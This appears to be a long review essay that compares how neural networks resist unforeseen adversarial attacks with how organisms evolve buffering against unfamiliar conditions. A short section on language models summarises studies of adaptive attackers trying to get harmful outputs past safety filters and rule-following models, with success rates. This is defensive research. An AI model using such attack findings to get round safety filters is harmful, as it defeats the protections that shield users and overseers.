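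The table gives percent accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes. "All five" counts only the pictures that the model classifies correctly under each of the five attacks listed before it.

| Training | No attack | L-infinity | L2 | JPEG | Warping | Recolouring | All five | Perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| L2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
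| Perceptual | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

Perceptual training used none of the five attacks. It does better than L2 training against warping and recolouring, but slightly worse against the other three. On CIFAR-10, a version of it did better against warping and recolouring than networks trained on them. It reached 64.5% accuracy against warping, compared with 53.9%, and 67.5% against recolouring, compared with 65.0%.

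The method relies on unseen perturbations being small in LPIPS distance, which is largely true of the five attacks in the test. Nearly every picture that the network could be made to misclassify with an L2 or warping attack was also vulnerable to the perceptual attack, which suggests that the training set S already covered much of what these attacks can do. Much of the success therefore comes from this overlap rather than from transfer in the strict sense. The method is no less useful for this, because a single limit on LPIPS distance covers changes that have very different sizes in any Lp norm. But it does not cover a conspicuous sticker on a road sign, which visibly changes the picture without changing its meaning.

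The last column shows that robustness within S is also poor. Only 2.4% of pictures withstood the full perceptual attack, so the 32.5% that withstood the five named attacks is a weak guide to robustness against the worst imperceptible change an attacker could find.

### Less sensitive features

A different approach keeps the usual training attack and makes the network's features respond less to it. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, call the response "variation". For a feature extractor h and a set N(x) of allowed versions of each input x, it is:

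V(h, N) = average over x of [ max over x₁, x₂ ∈ N(x) of ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖₂ ]

Let S be the set used in training and T a larger set that contains S along with the unseen perturbations. Let σ be the most that the classifier's output can change per unit of change in the features, and ρ the most that the loss can change per unit of change in that output. Then:

loss under T − loss under S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

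This holds because, for any picture, the worst version in S and the worst version in T both belong to T, so their features can differ by no more than the maximum in the definition of V(h, T). ρ and σ then convert that difference into a difference in loss.

Nobody can measure V(h, T) before the new attack appears, so relating it to V(h, S) requires a further assumption. Dai and colleagues assume that there is an increasing "expansion function" s, with s(0) = 0, such that V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S)) for every feature extractor h that the training could produce.

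Suppose the features are weighted sums of pixels, and each pixel can change by up to 0.01 under S and 0.03 under T. Every possible change in the features is three times as large under T, so s(v) = 3v. If V(h, S) is 0.2 and ρσ = 1, the unseen perturbations can raise the loss by at most 0.6. Now suppose S allows changes only in the left half of the picture and T allows them everywhere. Features that depend only on the right half don't vary under S but may vary a lot under T. No expansion function exists in this case, so reducing V(h, S) doesn't guarantee any protection against T.

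Pixel noise is closer to the favourable case because it allows small steps in every direction, including a slight shift of every pixel towards blue. The network's response to these steps gives some indication of how it will respond to a full recolouring.

The training method, variation regularisation, adds a penalty to the adversarial loss. For each picture, it searches S for the two versions whose features are farthest apart and penalises that distance. These are accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (in percent):

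| Training | No attack | Attack used in training | That attack or warping | All attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 88.5 | 66.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| L2 with penalty | 85.2 | 67.4 | 34.4 | 11.8 |
| L-infinity | 82.8 | 47.5 | 4.4 | 2.5 |
| L-infinity with penalty | 72.9 | 48.8 | 18.6 | 12.6 |

In the last two columns, the attacker picks whichever attack works on each picture. The last column also includes recolouring and larger L2 and L-infinity perturbations. The penalty lowered ordinary accuracy by up to 10 points here. On CIFAR-100, it raised the final figure for L-infinity training only from 2.4% to 3.5%. Combined with perceptual training, it raised accuracy against the full perceptual attack on CIFAR-10 from 9.8% to 30.8%.

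Dai and colleagues tested the key assumption on 315 saved versions of 15 networks. For pairs of L2 and L-infinity sets, a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded V(h, T). They acknowledge that the bound can be loose and that an expansion function may not exist for neural networks in general.

Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization*, aim for features that do not reveal whether an input has been attacked. They start from a bound in the theory of domain adaptation, which concerns models that move from one kind of data to another:

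error on attacked inputs ≤ error on clean inputs + ½d + c

Here c is a constant, and ½d measures how well the best available test can tell attacked features from clean ones. If that test flags 80% of attacked inputs and 30% of clean ones, ½d is 0.5. If training brings the rates to 55% and 50%, it falls to 0.05. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Update the features and the classifier to label clean pictures correctly.
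2. Train a second network, the discriminator, to tell the features of clean pictures from those of attacked ones.
3. Update the features so that the discriminator makes more mistakes.

The method can protect against a new attack if that attack would leave the same traces in the features that the discriminator has learned to detect, but this reasoning does not cover attacks that leave different traces. Bashivan and colleagues tested the method against nine attacks at a range of strengths and report that it often did better than most earlier defences.

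Purification cleans each picture before it reaches the classifier. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports 65.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against L1 attacks and 73.6% against L2 attacks, both new to the defence. The method depends on the cleaning step removing a disturbance without removing what identifies the object. This doesn't always happen, since an earlier purifier, DiffPure, scored only 13.5% against L1 attacks on CIFAR-100.

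### Adapting to attacks as they appear

A defender who cannot predict the next attack may still be able to respond quickly. In their 2025 work on continual training, Dai and colleagues set a strict limit on loss for known attacks and a looser one for attacks discovered within a grace period. The network therefore needs some protection against a new attack from the start, and must meet the strict limit by the end of the grace period without losing the protection it already had.

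Researchers trained a network on L2 attacks on CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned it on three more attacks in turn, using only the newest attack at each stage. They trained a second network the same way, but added a penalty on how far attacks move its outputs. The table shows the percent accuracy after each stage.

| Latest attack in training | L2 | Warping | L2, with penalty | Warping, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
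| L2 | 69.7 | 2.1 | 69.8 | 48.2 |
| Warping | 45.5 | 54.5 | 62.2 | 61.5 |
| L-infinity | 70.5 | 11.2 | 69.2 | 47.3 |
| Recolouring | 66.5 | 3.9 | 61.6 | 25.8 |

In the first row, the penalty raised accuracy against warping by 46 points before the network had trained on any warped pictures. As with variation regularisation, the assumption is that the outputs' response to the known attack indicates their response to the new one.

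In the later rows, training on L-infinity attacks without the penalty restored protection against L2 attacks but quickly removed most of the protection against warping. The penalty slowed this loss but did not stop it.

Mixing old attacks back into the training alongside the penalty raised the share of pictures that withstood all four attacks at the end from 19.2% to 34.9%. With neither, the share was 2.5%. Training on all four attacks from scratch reached 37.4% but took 61 hours instead of 27.

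*Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) reduces forgetting by giving each attack some parameters of its own. The method freezes a large pretrained network and adds small modules that the attacks share. Each new attack gets a router that chooses a combination of modules, and a separate network selects the router for each picture. After training on a sequence of seven attacks on ImageNet, accuracy was 61 to 64% on each, compared with 41 to 51% for standard adversarial training. Because all seven attacks were used in training, and several are just different ways of searching for pixel noise, the result is evidence that the method reduces forgetting, not that robustness transfers to new attacks. The test is still longer than usual, and *SHIELD* (2025) notes that an earlier framework for this problem had been tested on only two or three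 attacks.

When the designer knows the attack types in advance, another option is to train specialist networks and merge them. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains separate copies of a network on clean pictures, L-infinity attacks and L2 attacks, periodically averages their weights, and restarts every copy from the average. The paper reports a better balance of performance across the three kinds of input than earlier methods.

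Continual adaptation assumes less about the perturbation than perceptual training or variation regularisation does, but it depends on somebody noticing a new attack and collecting examples of it before it does too much harm.

### Language models

For language models, the corresponding question is whether training against one class of harmful prompts protects against others. Recent studies mostly measure how well a defence works when the attacker changes approach, which is a related problem.

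*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) examines two fixed defences against attackers that could revise their prompts after each failure. One is a filter called Llama Guard 3, and the other, SafeHarbor, looks up safety rules in a stored memory. On HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, one such attack succeeded 50% of the time against an undefended model, 39.9% with Llama Guard 3 and 35.2% with SafeHarbor. The defences therefore prevented only about 20% and 30% of the successes.

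In *CLaaS* (2026), a model had to follow a set of rules while an attacker tried to make it break them. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model with no special training for the task, kept to the rules in 54.3% of cases against one attempt, 27.2% against three and 16.1% against five. *CLaaS* attributes the decline to attackers learning from their earlier attempts, but repetition alone could produce a decline at least as steep. If the model had an independent 54.3% chance of withstanding each attempt, it would withstand three in 16% of cases and five in about 5%. The figures are better evidence of how the model handles more attempts than of how it handles a new type of attack.

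*CLaaS* also argues that showing the model examples of past attacks brings diminishing returns, because each new case combines rules in ways the examples may not cover. This would be a failure of transfer from examples in the prompt rather than from training.

Updating a defence after each new attack looks more promising. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that trains on prompts from one attack at a time. In one version, training on each attack stops once the filter blocks 95% of its prompts. The filter adapted to each new attack and kept its protection against earlier ones, so it seems to have avoided the severe forgetting seen in the image networks.

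None of these studies trains a model on one class of harmful prompts and tests it on a class left out of training. The closest results are the earlier ones on models that score text, where protection carried over better in one direction than the other between word swaps and inserted passages.

### Similarity, variety and representation

Similarity works in both directions, but transfer often does not. Laidlaw and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 show this clearly (accuracy in percent):

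| Training | L-infinity | L2 | Warping | Recolouring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| L-infinity | 49.0 | 19.2 | 4.8 | 54.5 |
| L2 | 39.5 | 47.8 | 7.8 | 53.5 |
| Warping | 0.1 | 0.2 | 53.9 | 5.1 |
| Recolouring | 8.5 | 3.9 | 0.0 | 65.0 |

Training on L-infinity attacks gives a network most of the protection against recolouring that training on recolouring does, but training on recolouring gives little protection against L-infinity attacks. This is probably because an L-infinity attack can change each pixel separately, while a recolouring changes all pixels of the same colour together, so L-infinity attacks have far more ways to do damage. The similarity of two kinds of perturbation also matters, since training on either of these doesn't help much against warping, but which kind allows a broader range of changes matters at least as much.

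Evidence that training on a variety of perturbations broadens protection is mixed. AugMix is the best evidence for it. But when Laidlaw and colleagues trained a network on all four attacks in the table, choosing one at random each time, it classified only 0.7% of pictures correctly under all four. Training on L2 alone gave 4.0%. Training on whichever attack gave the highest loss on each picture raised the figure to 21.4%, but perceptual training, which used none of the four, reached 27.8% in a quarter of the time. Training on more types of perturbation evidently does not guarantee broad protection. In its review of earlier work, *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* also describes limited gains from training against several threats, from new training objectives and from larger networks.

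The strongest evidence for the third condition, a representation that already ignores irrelevant change, comes from training with random noise. Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a network on L-infinity attacks and penalised any change in its outputs when they added random noise to the picture. Accuracy rose from 6.3% to 42.3% against warping and from 56.3% to 70.0% against recolouring. Neither similarity nor variety explains these gains well, because the training included only pixel noise, which looks nothing like warping.

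The claim risks being circular, since a network that ignores a perturbation is robust to it by definition. It is informative only if the designer can measure the insensitivity before the new attack appears, as variation under S allows. Even then, it predicts robustness to some attacks much better than to others. When the same researchers combined L2 training with a penalty on adversarial changes to the outputs, average accuracy over twelve attacks rose from 44.3% to 48.9%. About 60% of that gain came from higher accuracy against warping and recolouring, while accuracy fell slightly against glitch, Gabor and kaleidoscope patterns.

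The designer also needs a way to tell which changes are irrelevant. A penalty on the response to noise makes the network less sensitive in general, including to details it needs. In the experiment with random noise, accuracy fell from 85.5% to 78.0% on unaltered pictures and from 51.0% to 40.6% against the L-infinity attack used in training.

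## Does natural selection buffer organisms only against conditions they have met?

The objective in adversarial training has no term for perturbations outside the chosen set, and natural selection is limited in a similar way. An allele (a version of a gene) that would keep a fly's wings normal in a frost cannot spread because of that benefit in a population that never meets frost. How often frost must occur for selection to favor the allele depends on how much harm the frost does and on the size of the population.

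### The advantage of a buffering allele

Suppose that fitness w falls away from a best trait value θ along a bell curve:

w(z) = exp[ −(z − θ)² / (2ω²) ]

Here z is an individual's trait value and ω² sets the width of the curve, so a small ω² means strict selection. If trait values follow a normal distribution around θ with variance V, mean fitness is:

w̄ = √( ω² / (ω² + V) ) ≈ 1 − V / (2ω²)

The approximation holds when V is much smaller than ω². Variance lowers mean fitness by about V/(2ω²), even though the average individual has the best possible trait value. An allele that removes an amount ΔV of this variance, but only in a condition that occurs with frequency p, therefore has an advantage of about:

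s ≈ p · ΔV / (2ω²)

The table uses ΔV = 2, ω² = 20 and an effective population size N of 5,000. The last column gives the chance that a single new copy of the allele eventually spreads to the whole population, divided by the same chance for an allele with no effect. Both chances come from the geneticist Motoo Kimura's standard formula.

| How often the condition occurs | p | Advantage s | Chance of spreading, relative to an allele with no effect |
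|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 1 | 0.05 | about 950 times |
| Once in 100 generations | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 10 times |
| Once in 1,000 generations | 0.001 | 0.00005 | 1.6 times |
| Never | 0 | 0 | the same |

Drift, the random change in allele frequencies between generations, outweighs selection when s is below roughly 1/(2N), which is 0.0001 here. If the condition occurs once in a thousand generations, the allele's fate depends mostly on chance. In a population a hundred times larger, the threshold falls to 0.000001, and selection could favour the same allele. Selection can therefore respond to rarer conditions in species with larger populations.

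The bell curve is not essential to the argument. Proulx and Phillips (2005), in *The Opportunity for Canalization and the Evolution of Genetic Networks*, derive an upper limit on the advantage of any buffering gene, whatever the perturbation:

s ≤ L − μ, approximately, where L = Σ c(e) · p(e) if individuals meet different environments

L is the fitness load, the average loss of fitness that the perturbations cause. An environment e occurs with frequency p(e) and reduces fitness by c(e), so an environment that never occurs adds nothing to L. Mutations disable the buffering gene at rate μ, which also sets a minimum frequency for the environment that does not depend on population size. At one mutation per 100,000 copies, the rate in many of Proulx and Phillips's examples, the allele in the table can spread only if the condition it buffers against occurs at least once in 5,000 generations. If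 the condition is rarer, mutations disable the allele faster than selection can spread it.

### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes that the same trait value is best in every condition. If the best value differs between conditions, selection should favour plasticity instead, as de Visser, Hermisson and colleagues (2003) point out in *Evolution and Detection of Genetic Robustness*. The frequency of each condition still matters. Siegal and Bergman (2002), in *Waddington's canalization revisited*, summarise a model by Eshel and Matessi in which individuals randomly met environments with different best values. Selection in that model buffered development towards the value that suited the most common environment.

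The formula also leaves out any harm the allele does the rest of the time. A fitness loss of 0.0001 in ordinary conditions would be twice the benefit in the table's third row. Proulx and Phillips consider such harm the major limit on environmental canalization, because a change that stabilizes one system may impair another.

The timing of a condition matters too, if it is severe. Suppose that it kills 99.9% of unbuffered individuals. If it strikes one individual in a thousand in every generation, the load is about 0.001. If it instead strikes everybody at once, one generation in a thousand, long-run growth depends on the geometric mean of fitness, and the load becomes:

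1 − exp(0.001 × ln 0.001) ≈ 0.0069

This is nearly seven times as large, and well above the drift threshold for 5,000 individuals. A rare catastrophe can thus leave a lineage well buffered, provided the allele is still present when the catastrophe comes. Between catastrophes, selection does not maintain the allele, because individuals compete only with others alive at the same time. Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019), in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*, found that plasticity beneficial only across generations can still evolve as a by-product when short-term selection is inefficient.

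### Mutations are met, but rarely

Mutations occur in every population, but selection for buffering against them is usually weak. Proulx and Phillips analyze a duplicated gene whose second copy takes over if a mutation disables the first. The benefit is about equal to the first copy's mutation rate, but the second copy mutates at about the same rate, which cancels the benefit. Selection for buffering can be stronger in a larger network. If each gene mutates at a rate of one in 100,000, a new gene that masked every mutation in a network of 100 non-interacting genes would have an advantage of about 0.001.

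Selection for buffering against mutations is hardly any stronger when the mutations are more harmful. De Visser and colleagues explain that buffering against a more harmful mutation brings a larger benefit, but selection also keeps that mutation rarer, and the two effects roughly cancel. They do not cancel for environmental conditions, because the deaths from one frost do not make the next frost less likely.

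Organisms nevertheless tolerate many mutations. In yeast, up to half of the mutations that completely disable a gene have hardly any effect on fitness in the laboratory, although some might matter a lot in the wild. If direct selection is too weak to explain this tolerance, something else must produce it, and that cause might also buffer organisms against conditions they have never met.

### Congruence

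Congruence is the hypothesis that buffering against mutations evolves as a by-product of buffering against the environment. De Visser and colleagues trace it to J. B. S. Haldane's 1930 explanation of why one working copy of a gene is often enough. Haldane argued that organisms evolve to make surplus enzyme as a safety margin for unusual conditions, and that this surplus also compensates for the loss of one copy.

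A simple pathway shows how selection under one stress could also protect against stresses a species has never met. Suppose the pathway's output is E/(E + 1), where E is the amount of working enzyme. At E = 1, halving the enzyme cuts the output from 0.50 to 0.33, a loss of a third. At E = 9, halving it cuts the output from 0.90 to 0.82, a loss of 9%. If cold spells often halve the enzyme's activity, selection may favour the larger amount. The surplus then protects against a mutation that halves the supply, and equally against a new toxin that disables half of the enzyme. It does not protect against a toxin that disrupts a different process.

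In the earlier formula, ΔV can be large in a condition where p is zero. The allele spreads because of its effect in the cold, but it also changes the response to the toxin. This change could also be harmful, and selection would not remove it.

Most work on congruence concerns mutations. In *A population genetic theory of canalization*, Wagner, Booth and Bagheri-Chaichian (1997) modelled the evolution of environmental and genetic canalization. According to Siegal and Bergman's summary, stronger stabilizing selection in the model steadily increased buffering against the environment, but increased buffering against mutations only up to a point. Beyond that point, selection removed too much of the genetic variation that makes buffering against mutations useful. Wagner and colleagues suggested that the evolution of environmental canalization might also produce genetic canalization.

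Ancel and Fontana (2000) found such a link in simulated RNA, a molecule that folds into a shape but can switch between shapes because of heat. Selection for molecules that kept their shape despite the heat also made their shapes more resistant to mutations. Eventually evolution stalled, because mutations no longer produced new shapes for selection to act on.

Meiklejohn and Hartl (2002) argued for the same link in organisms generally. This is plausible because, by the estimates that de Visser and colleagues cite, new mutations add only 0.1 to 1% as much variance to a trait in each generation as the environment does. A mechanism that buffers against both mutations and environmental variation would therefore have evolved mainly in response to the environment.

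But buffering mechanisms can also be specific. Hsp90, a protein that helps other proteins fold, buffers bristle number and wing veins in fruit flies against the external environment, but it does not reduce the random differences between a fly's left and right sides. In another experiment on fruit flies, selection made the two sides more alike in bristle number without making the trait less variable between flies. A study of 262 limb traits in fetal mice did find that the two kinds of stability went together, though stronger selection on some traits than on others could explain that without a shared mechanism. De Visser and colleagues see no reason to expect one mechanism to work against every source of perturbation.

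### Robustness from stable development

Buffering might also arise in any system complex enough to build an organism, whatever its history. Wright and later Kacser and Burns argued this for metabolism, where output levels off as enzyme activity rises. On that view, organisms get the surplus in the example above by evolving a high output, even without exposure to cold spells. De Visser and colleagues call such robustness intrinsic.

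Siegal and Bergman tested the idea on simulated gene networks. Each of 500 individuals had ten genes and a table of numbers wᵢⱼ for the effect of gene j on gene i. One generation went as follows:

1. Start every individual from the same pattern of gene activity.
2. Update each gene's activity sᵢ by the rule sᵢ(t + 1) = f( Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ(t) ), where f is an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1.
3. Discard any individual whose pattern has not settled within 100 updates.
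4. Apply stabilizing selection for a particular final pattern, or skip this step.
5. Mate the survivors, mix their tables in the offspring, and replace a few of the numbers at random.

Over 400 generations, the networks became much less sensitive to mutations, even when step 4 was omitted and any stable pattern was acceptable. Densely connected networks changed the most. Among those with three quarters of all possible connections, the share of mutations that left development stable rose from 73% to 95%. Siegal and Bergman concluded that canalization may be inevitable in complex development and need not result from stabilizing selection.

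The simulation is weaker evidence about conditions that organisms have not met than this conclusion might suggest. Although it did not select for a particular trait, it exposed the networks to mutations in every generation, and step 3 removed any network that a mutation had made unstable. Siegal and Bergman left varying the environment for later work.

Rünneburger and Le Rouzic (2016), in *Why and how genetic canalization evolves in gene regulatory networks*, ran a related model with six genes for 10,000 generations. Selection against unstable development alone again produced strong buffering. When they also selected two of the genes for half their maximum activity, those two stayed sensitive. A typical mutation shifted their activity by about 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.004 for the other four. Genes selected to be fully on or fully off became very well buffered, presumably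 because the S-shaped curve is flat at its ends, so changes in input barely affect the output. Intrinsic robustness therefore depends on what the network has to do, and it was weakest for an intermediate value, the usual target of stabilizing selection.

Real gene networks seem to have rules whose outputs are unaffected by many disturbances. *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* (Kadelka, 2026) reviews models in which each gene is either on or off. A rule is canalizing, in the mathematical sense, if one input can fix the output regardless of the others. An example is "on if A is on, or if B and C both are". While A is on, changes in B and C don't affect the output, whether they were caused by a mutation, heat or an unfamiliar chemical. Flipping one input at random changes the output of this rule about 42% of the time, whereas it always changes the output of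 a rule that depends on whether an odd number of inputs are on.

In 122 models that experts had built of biological processes, nearly all the rules were canalizing. Such rules are rare among random rules, and become rarer as the number of inputs grows. Experts may have preferred simple rules where data were scarce, which would exaggerate the pattern. Kadelka leaves open whether any of the mathematical measures of canalization matches what Waddington meant, and calls for large studies comparing them with measured robustness.

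### What yeast can and cannot show

Yeast provides the broadest experimental evidence, because researchers have a collection of strains that each lack one gene. In *Network Hubs Buffer Environmental Variation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, Levy and Siegal (2008) analysed 4,718 of these strains to find genes whose loss makes cells more variable. They used images of about 200 cells per strain, with 220 measurements such as cell size and bud angle. They reduced these measurements to 70 representative traits and corrected each trait's variability for its mean. They then scored every strain on the 35 traits in which it was most variable.

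The screen picked out 502 genes. About a third of them were probably false positives, which leaves an estimated 333 that do buffer variation. When Levy and Siegal remeasured the strains for 50 of the strongest candidates, they were still clearly more variable as a group than 50 other strains. One exception was the strain without RAD27, a gene whose loss raises the mutation rate. Its cells had probably looked variable at first because they had accumulated different mutations.

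This is good evidence that buffering is widespread and depends on many genes. But we can learn little from it about conditions yeast has never met, because all the cells grew in one constant medium. The "environmental variation" in the title consists of small random fluctuations in and around each cell, which yeast has always met. The screen also doesn't show that the genes evolved as buffers. *A model of developmental canalization, applied to human cranial form* points out that an allele that destabilises development is not necessarily evidence of evolved canalization. A gene can keep cells uniform simply because its ordinary function is important.

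In *Genes Confer Similar Robustness to Environmental, Stochastic, and Genetic Perturbations in Yeast*, Lehner (2010) asked whether the same genes protect against different kinds of perturbation. For each strain, Lehner counted the conditions in which it grew poorly and the second mutations it could not tolerate. To measure random variation between cells, he used Levy and Siegal's score.

Proulx, Nuzhdin and Promislow (2007), in *Direct Selection on Genetic Robustness Revealed in the Yeast Transcriptome*, had put a similar question to a different trait, the activity of each of more than 5,000 genes. They measured how steady that activity was across 35 stressful environments, 167 strains with a missing gene, and 30 wild strains from Californian vineyards. In both studies the kinds of robustness went together, but loosely:

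| Study | Kinds of robustness compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Lehner | Growth conditions and second mutations | 0.39 |
| Lehner | The same, without conditions that used small-molecule inhibitors | 0.34 |
| Lehner | Growth conditions and random variation | 0.18 to 0.22 |
| Proulx and colleagues | Environments and missing genes | 0.26 |
| Proulx and colleagues | Environments and wild strains' genetic differences | 0.13 |

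Measurement error probably makes the link look weaker than it is. In Lehner's data, the agreement between two separate screens of growth conditions was only 0.39. The link could also look stronger than it is, because a generally sickly strain would do badly in most conditions and tolerate few further mutations, even if the missing gene had no particular buffering role.

Proulx and colleagues argued that congruence, in which buffering against genetic change is a by-product of buffering against the environment, is only part of the explanation. If it were the whole explanation, their two measures of genetic robustness should not correlate after controlling for environmental robustness, but the correlation fell only from 0.18 to 0.15. Genes whose proteins interact with many others were also slightly steadier under genetic change, as expected if selection had favoured buffering where it could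 mask the most mutations. However, some of the remaining correlation could be due to an imperfect measure of environmental robustness or to intrinsic properties of the network.

The two studies' results make it more likely that protection against one disturbance extends to another, because some of the same genes are involved. But neither study sorted its environments by whether wild yeast had met them, so the results cannot show how well that protection extends to disturbances new to the lineage.

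The evidence from animals is also mixed. *Potential contribution of intrinsic developmental stability toward body plan conservation* reports that the phylotypic period, the stage at which the embryos of related animals look most alike, is stable against random noise, mutations and environmental change. But its embryos were not genetically identical, so small genetic differences may have affected the measure of noise. In *Canalisation and plasticity on the developmental manifold of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Jordan and Miska (2023) recorded 673 growth curves from nematode worms of five genotypes on four bacterial diets. Traits that varied together among worms in the same conditions tended to shift together when the diet or genotype changed, which suggests shared control. But the main direction of variation corresponded to diet and the second to genotype, so environmental and genetic changes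 evidently do not affect development in exactly the same way.

### More environments in one lifetime

If shared mechanisms extend buffering to new conditions, organisms that cope with many conditions might be better prepared for a new one. Iwasaki, Tsuda and Kawata (2013), in *Genetic and environmental factors affecting cryptic variations in gene regulatory networks*, simulated populations of 100,000 single-celled individuals, each with a network of 20 genes in the standard setting. Every individual met between one and six environments in its lifetime, each with its own signal and best pattern of gene activity. Fitness was the geometric mean across these environments, so failure in one greatly reduced overall fitness. Once a population had adapted, it evolved for another 20,000 generations and then met a new signal.

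To measure cryptic genetic variation, Iwasaki and colleagues divided the range of possible traits into cells and counted how many cells the population occupied. They subtracted the count in a familiar environment from the count in a new one. Each additional environment in the population's history lowered this difference by about 4.5 cells on average. Populations that had evolved in more environments used more of the network, so fewer mutations could build up without affecting traits in familiar environments.

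Stronger selection within the familiar environments reduced the visible variation there, as stabilizing selection should. It reduced variation in the new environment by about as much, so the extra variation that appeared in the new environment was about as large as before.

Increasing the number of environments also favoured larger and denser networks, which can hold more cryptic variation. This opposed the main effect but did not outweigh it in these runs. The measure captures how much individuals differ from one another in the new environment, not how close they stay to a useful trait value, so a population could score well even if its members all responded badly in the same way.

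### The decay of unused buffering

In the populations that met few environments, genes that were not in use mutated and dropped out of the network without affecting fitness. The same can happen to any capacity that a population has stopped using. *The loss of adaptive plasticity during long periods of environmental stasis* (2007) calculates how long the loss takes. The expected time depends mainly on the term:

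1 / (m + k/2)

Here m is the rate at which mutations destroy the capacity, and k is the advantage of individuals without it, which spend no resources maintaining it. Population size enters only through its logarithm, so a large population does not keep the capacity much longer. With m at one in 100,000, the term is 100,000 generations if k is zero, about 17,000 if k is 0.0001, and about 2,000 if k is 0.001. Buffering that takes few resources to maintain can therefore persist long after the conditions that favoured it have gone, and an organism that copes well with an apparently new stress may do so because of a stress its distant ancestors met.

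Experiments cover much shorter periods. *Environmental heterogeneity does not affect levels of phenotypic plasticity in natural populations* compared freshly caught Danish fruit flies with a population that had spent more than 100 generations in the laboratory. The two populations differed in average performance on almost every trait, but their plasticity was generally similar. The laboratory population was less plastic only in development time. So little change is unsurprising if maintaining plasticity barely reduces fitness.

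*Plasticity is a locally adapted trait with consequences for ecological dynamics* reports a less clear result for mites, whose plasticity in both age and size fell within 18 weeks of capture from the wild. It fell in variable environments as well as constant ones, so a lack of variation cannot be the main reason. Plasticity in age later recovered, most strongly in the variable environments, but plasticity in size did not. These experiments measured the capacity to change with conditions rather than to stay constant, so they are only indirect evidence about buffering.

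Buffering should decay most slowly where it relies on mechanisms the organism also needs every day. Heat-shock proteins, for example, often have vital functions in unstressed cells, as de Visser and colleagues note. A mutation that disables such a protein does immediate harm, even without a heatwave, so selection removes it. Selection directly maintains only the buffering that a population uses, but through shared mechanisms it can also preserve some protection against conditions the population has never met. How well these mechanisms protect against a new condition depends on whether it disturbs a process they already stabilize.

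## What happens when organisms meet conditions outside their history?

Selection cannot favour an allele for its effects in conditions that never occur, so organisms should be less well buffered against new conditions than against familiar ones. Biologists have tested this prediction mainly by looking for cryptic genetic variation, since families that start to differ in a new condition cannot all be well buffered against it. Other researchers evolve populations under known conditions for tens or hundreds of generations, then expose them to a new stress. This method is closer than the first to testing a neural network on held-out attacks, because the researcher controls the population's history.

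### Disabling a buffer

The best-known evidence of hidden variation comes from disabling a buffer, not from changing the environment. In 1998, Rutherford and Lindquist impaired the folding protein Hsp90 in fruit flies, and new physical forms appeared. They proposed that the flies already carried the underlying genetic differences, and that a changing environment could expose such differences in nature by impairing Hsp90. Sato lists similar results from plants, bacteria and fish.

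Sato also describes evidence against this interpretation. Several later studies looked for an effect of Hsp90 on specific traits in fruit flies and found nothing convincing. Reducing Hsp90 in flies also activates transposons, stretches of DNA that can insert themselves elsewhere in the genome, so some of the new forms may come from new mutations. Finding the same abnormality in related flies is not enough to show that they inherited it, because a fly's genetic background may affect where transposons insert, and relatives could therefore acquire the same mutation.

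Other folding proteins seem to buffer development against heat in particular. In crosses between two closely related sea squirt species from waters of different temperatures, how stably the offspring developed in warm water depended on the mother's species. Hsp90 gene activity did not follow this pattern, and the researchers instead identified the proteins DNAJC3 and DNAJC10 as important.

Sato described then-unpublished experiments that tested the worm versions of both genes in nematodes by counting certain skin cells. A normal adult has 16 of these cells in each row. Warmth alone did not make the count more variable, but warmth combined with suppressing DNAJC3 did. Suppressing DNAJC10 made the count more variable even without heat. DNAJC3 therefore looks like a buffer against one type of disturbance, while DNAJC10 is also needed in ordinary conditions.

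### New, or only stressful?

A harsh environment tests the prediction only if it is also new to the population. *Why does the magnitude of genotype‐by‐environment interaction vary?* defines a novel environment as one that a population has not experienced in its recent evolutionary history. By that definition, even a severe drought is not novel if droughts were part of that history, and an unfamiliar food is novel even if it is nourishing.

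Many experiments expose organisms to conditions that are both new and stressful, but stress alone can change how much genetic variation is visible. In *Two common, often coexisting grassland plant species differ in their evolutionary potential*, experimental drought increased the total genetic variance of red clover but left the genetic architecture of a brome grass unchanged. Both plants' ancestors presumably lived through many droughts, so novelty probably doesn't explain the increase in clover.

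### Tadpoles on an unfamiliar diet

In *Competition's Role in Shaping Cryptic Genetic Variation*, Terry, Nesta and colleagues (2026) varied novelty and stress separately. They collected eggs of the Eastern spadefoot, a North American toad, from eight clutches and reared the tadpoles in 256 small tanks, each holding only siblings. Half the tanks received brine shrimp and half received fish pellets, a substitute for the usual diet of detritus. For each diet, half the tanks held three tadpoles and half held eight, low and high densities for natural ponds. Crowded tadpoles had more contact with rivals but still had unlimited food.

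Tadpoles of *Spea*, a group of spadefoot toads, can develop into a carnivorous form with large jaw muscles and a short gut when they eat shrimp. The Eastern spadefoot belongs to a sister group that never evolved this form, so researchers use its tadpoles as a stand-in for *Spea*'s ancestors.

The study measured heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences:

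H² = 2V_F / (V_F + V_M + V_W)

V_F is the variance between families, V_M the variance between tanks, and V_W the variance within families. The factor of 2 is needed because full siblings share about half their genetic variation, so differences between families reflect only about half of it.

| Trait | Usual diet, uncrowded | Shrimp, uncrowded | Usual diet, crowded | Shrimp, crowded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
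| Body length | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Gut length | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.66 |
| Jaw muscle area | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
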